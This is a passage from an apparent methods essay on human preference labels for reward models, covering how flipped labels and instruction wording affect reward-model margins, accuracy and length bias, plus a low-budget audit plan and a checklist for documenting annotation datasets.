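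The participants' written reasons are better evidence of real viewpoints. In one case, two of three people accepted interpreting a village proverb as a gentle cultural invitation, but that interpretation lost to practical advice, which had more support. An annotator can accept three answers and strongly prefer one, so asking which answers are acceptable shouldn't replace asking which is preferred. Asking both questions, at least on a sample, would distinguish people who reject an answer from people who only rank it second.

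### What flipped labels do to a reward model

To see how incorrect labels affect training, Wu reversed the labels on some of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's training data. Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels.

The smaller model's average margin (how far the chosen answer scores above the rejected one) fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's did when about 33% were. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, hardly changed. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20%, and 4.5 with 30%.

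The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. If 80% of annotators prefer answer A, it scores 1.39 higher than the other answer. Randomly reversing 16% of the labels lowers A's share to about 70% and its lead to 0.87, but A still ranks first. Changes in individual rankings can also cancel out in the accuracy figure. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. About 6.1% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, though some of these changes might occur between any two training runs.

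Random errors also made the smaller model rely more on answer length. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were wrong. So an auditor who finds that a reward model favors long answers can't assume that annotators wanted them.

Wu then reversed every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Wording probably sways annotators most when two answers are close, so instrument effects may do more damage than we would expect from their overall frequency. But a new wording would rarely reverse every close label, so Wu's test is an extreme case.

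Random flips resemble careless answers more than instrument effects. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer the longer answer. If 10% of their labels are reversed at random, 54% still favor it. If the wording of the instructions moves 10 percentage points of the labels toward brevity, only 45% do, and the reward model favors the shorter answer. Accuracy would be even less likely to reveal this shift than in Wu's experiment, where the test labels stayed intact. If a developer splits one dataset into training and test sets, the wording affects both in the same way, and accuracy may not fall at all.

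Random answers weaken a reward model's preferences but rarely reverse them, whereas removing people can change whose views the model learns. Data collectors should therefore usually gather more labels on pairs with unstable answers, or give those labels less weight, and exclude only annotators who also fail on obvious pairs. If answers change between equivalent wordings, collectors should use several wordings when gathering the additional labels.

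### A plan for a small budget

Developers may not be able to afford all these checks, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that even a few repeated items provide some information, and a modest plan can cover wording and vendors as well. Suppose a project pays $5,000 for 10,000 labels from 200 annotators, 100 at each of two vendors. Each annotator labels 50 pairs, and most pairs get one label.

- **Two instruction versions.** Each vendor randomly assigns half of its annotators to each version. This requires no extra labels, only time to write and discuss the second version. With 100 people per version, the test can detect a difference of slightly more than 5 percentage points, under the same assumptions as the earlier wording test.
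- **A repeated subset.** Annotators judge two or three of their own pairs again in a later session. These 500 labels cost $250 and estimate the group's repeat rate to within about ±4 points.
- **Items shared by both vendors.** Each annotator's 50 pairs include 5 from a common set of 50. Every shared pair gets 20 labels, five from each combination of vendor and instruction version. These 1,000 labels cover 950 fewer pairs than they otherwise would, and labeling the missing pairs costs $475.

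The plan costs $725 in total, or 14.5% of the original budget. If discovering a serious flaw later would mean collecting everything again for $5,000, the plan saves money on average when its chance of preventing that is above about one in seven.

The vendor comparison is the least precise part. Its margin of error is about ±7 points, so it can detect only large gaps, whether they come from procedures or recruitment. As in the stability check, half of the annotators can get the other instruction version in the later session at no extra cost. The shared pairs will also show where opinion is divided, although 20 labels per pair give only a rough estimate of the split.

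### What to document

A dataset's documentation should let someone else repeat these analyses. Teams often don't record even the checks they perform. Eight of the ten people interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* said they looked through a sample of labels to see whether they seemed right, but these reviews were informal and the teams didn't publish the results.

The description of the dataset should contain:

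- whether annotators gave their own view or applied a rule, and what they believed the labels were for;
- the exact question, every dated version of the instructions, and all examples, training materials and advice in chat;
- screenshots of each layout, with every answer option;
- how the collector chose the prompts and answers, which models wrote the answers, and how the text was prepared for display;
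- how each vendor recruited, screened, paid and supervised annotators, and whether they could discuss items;
- every rule for removing or combining labels, how many labels it affected, and the main results without it;
- the results of repeated items, wording tests and vendor comparisons, including those that found no clear difference.

Keeping or removing text formatting could affect whether annotators prefer a chatbot's lists to its paragraphs, though the choice can seem too minor to mention. One interviewee faced this choice when having crowdworkers judge the clarity of websites' terms of service. Removing the page formatting could lose bold type and font sizes, while leaving the code in could make the text hard to read.

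Each label also needs its own record, with an anonymous annotator ID, the vendor, instruction version, layout, date and session, answer positions, and the item's place in the sequence. The record should mark repeated items and keep the original label alongside any revision. An analyst has to know which guideline the annotator followed for each label, so a general statement that the project used two guidelines isn't enough.

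Publishing annotators' characteristics is harder. Xu and Jurgens warn that demographic data can compromise privacy, and a long record of one person's opinions may identify them even without a name. Data collectors can release broad age groups and regions and restrict access to the rest. The instruction version and screen layout reveal almost nothing about a person, so privacy is no reason to withhold them.
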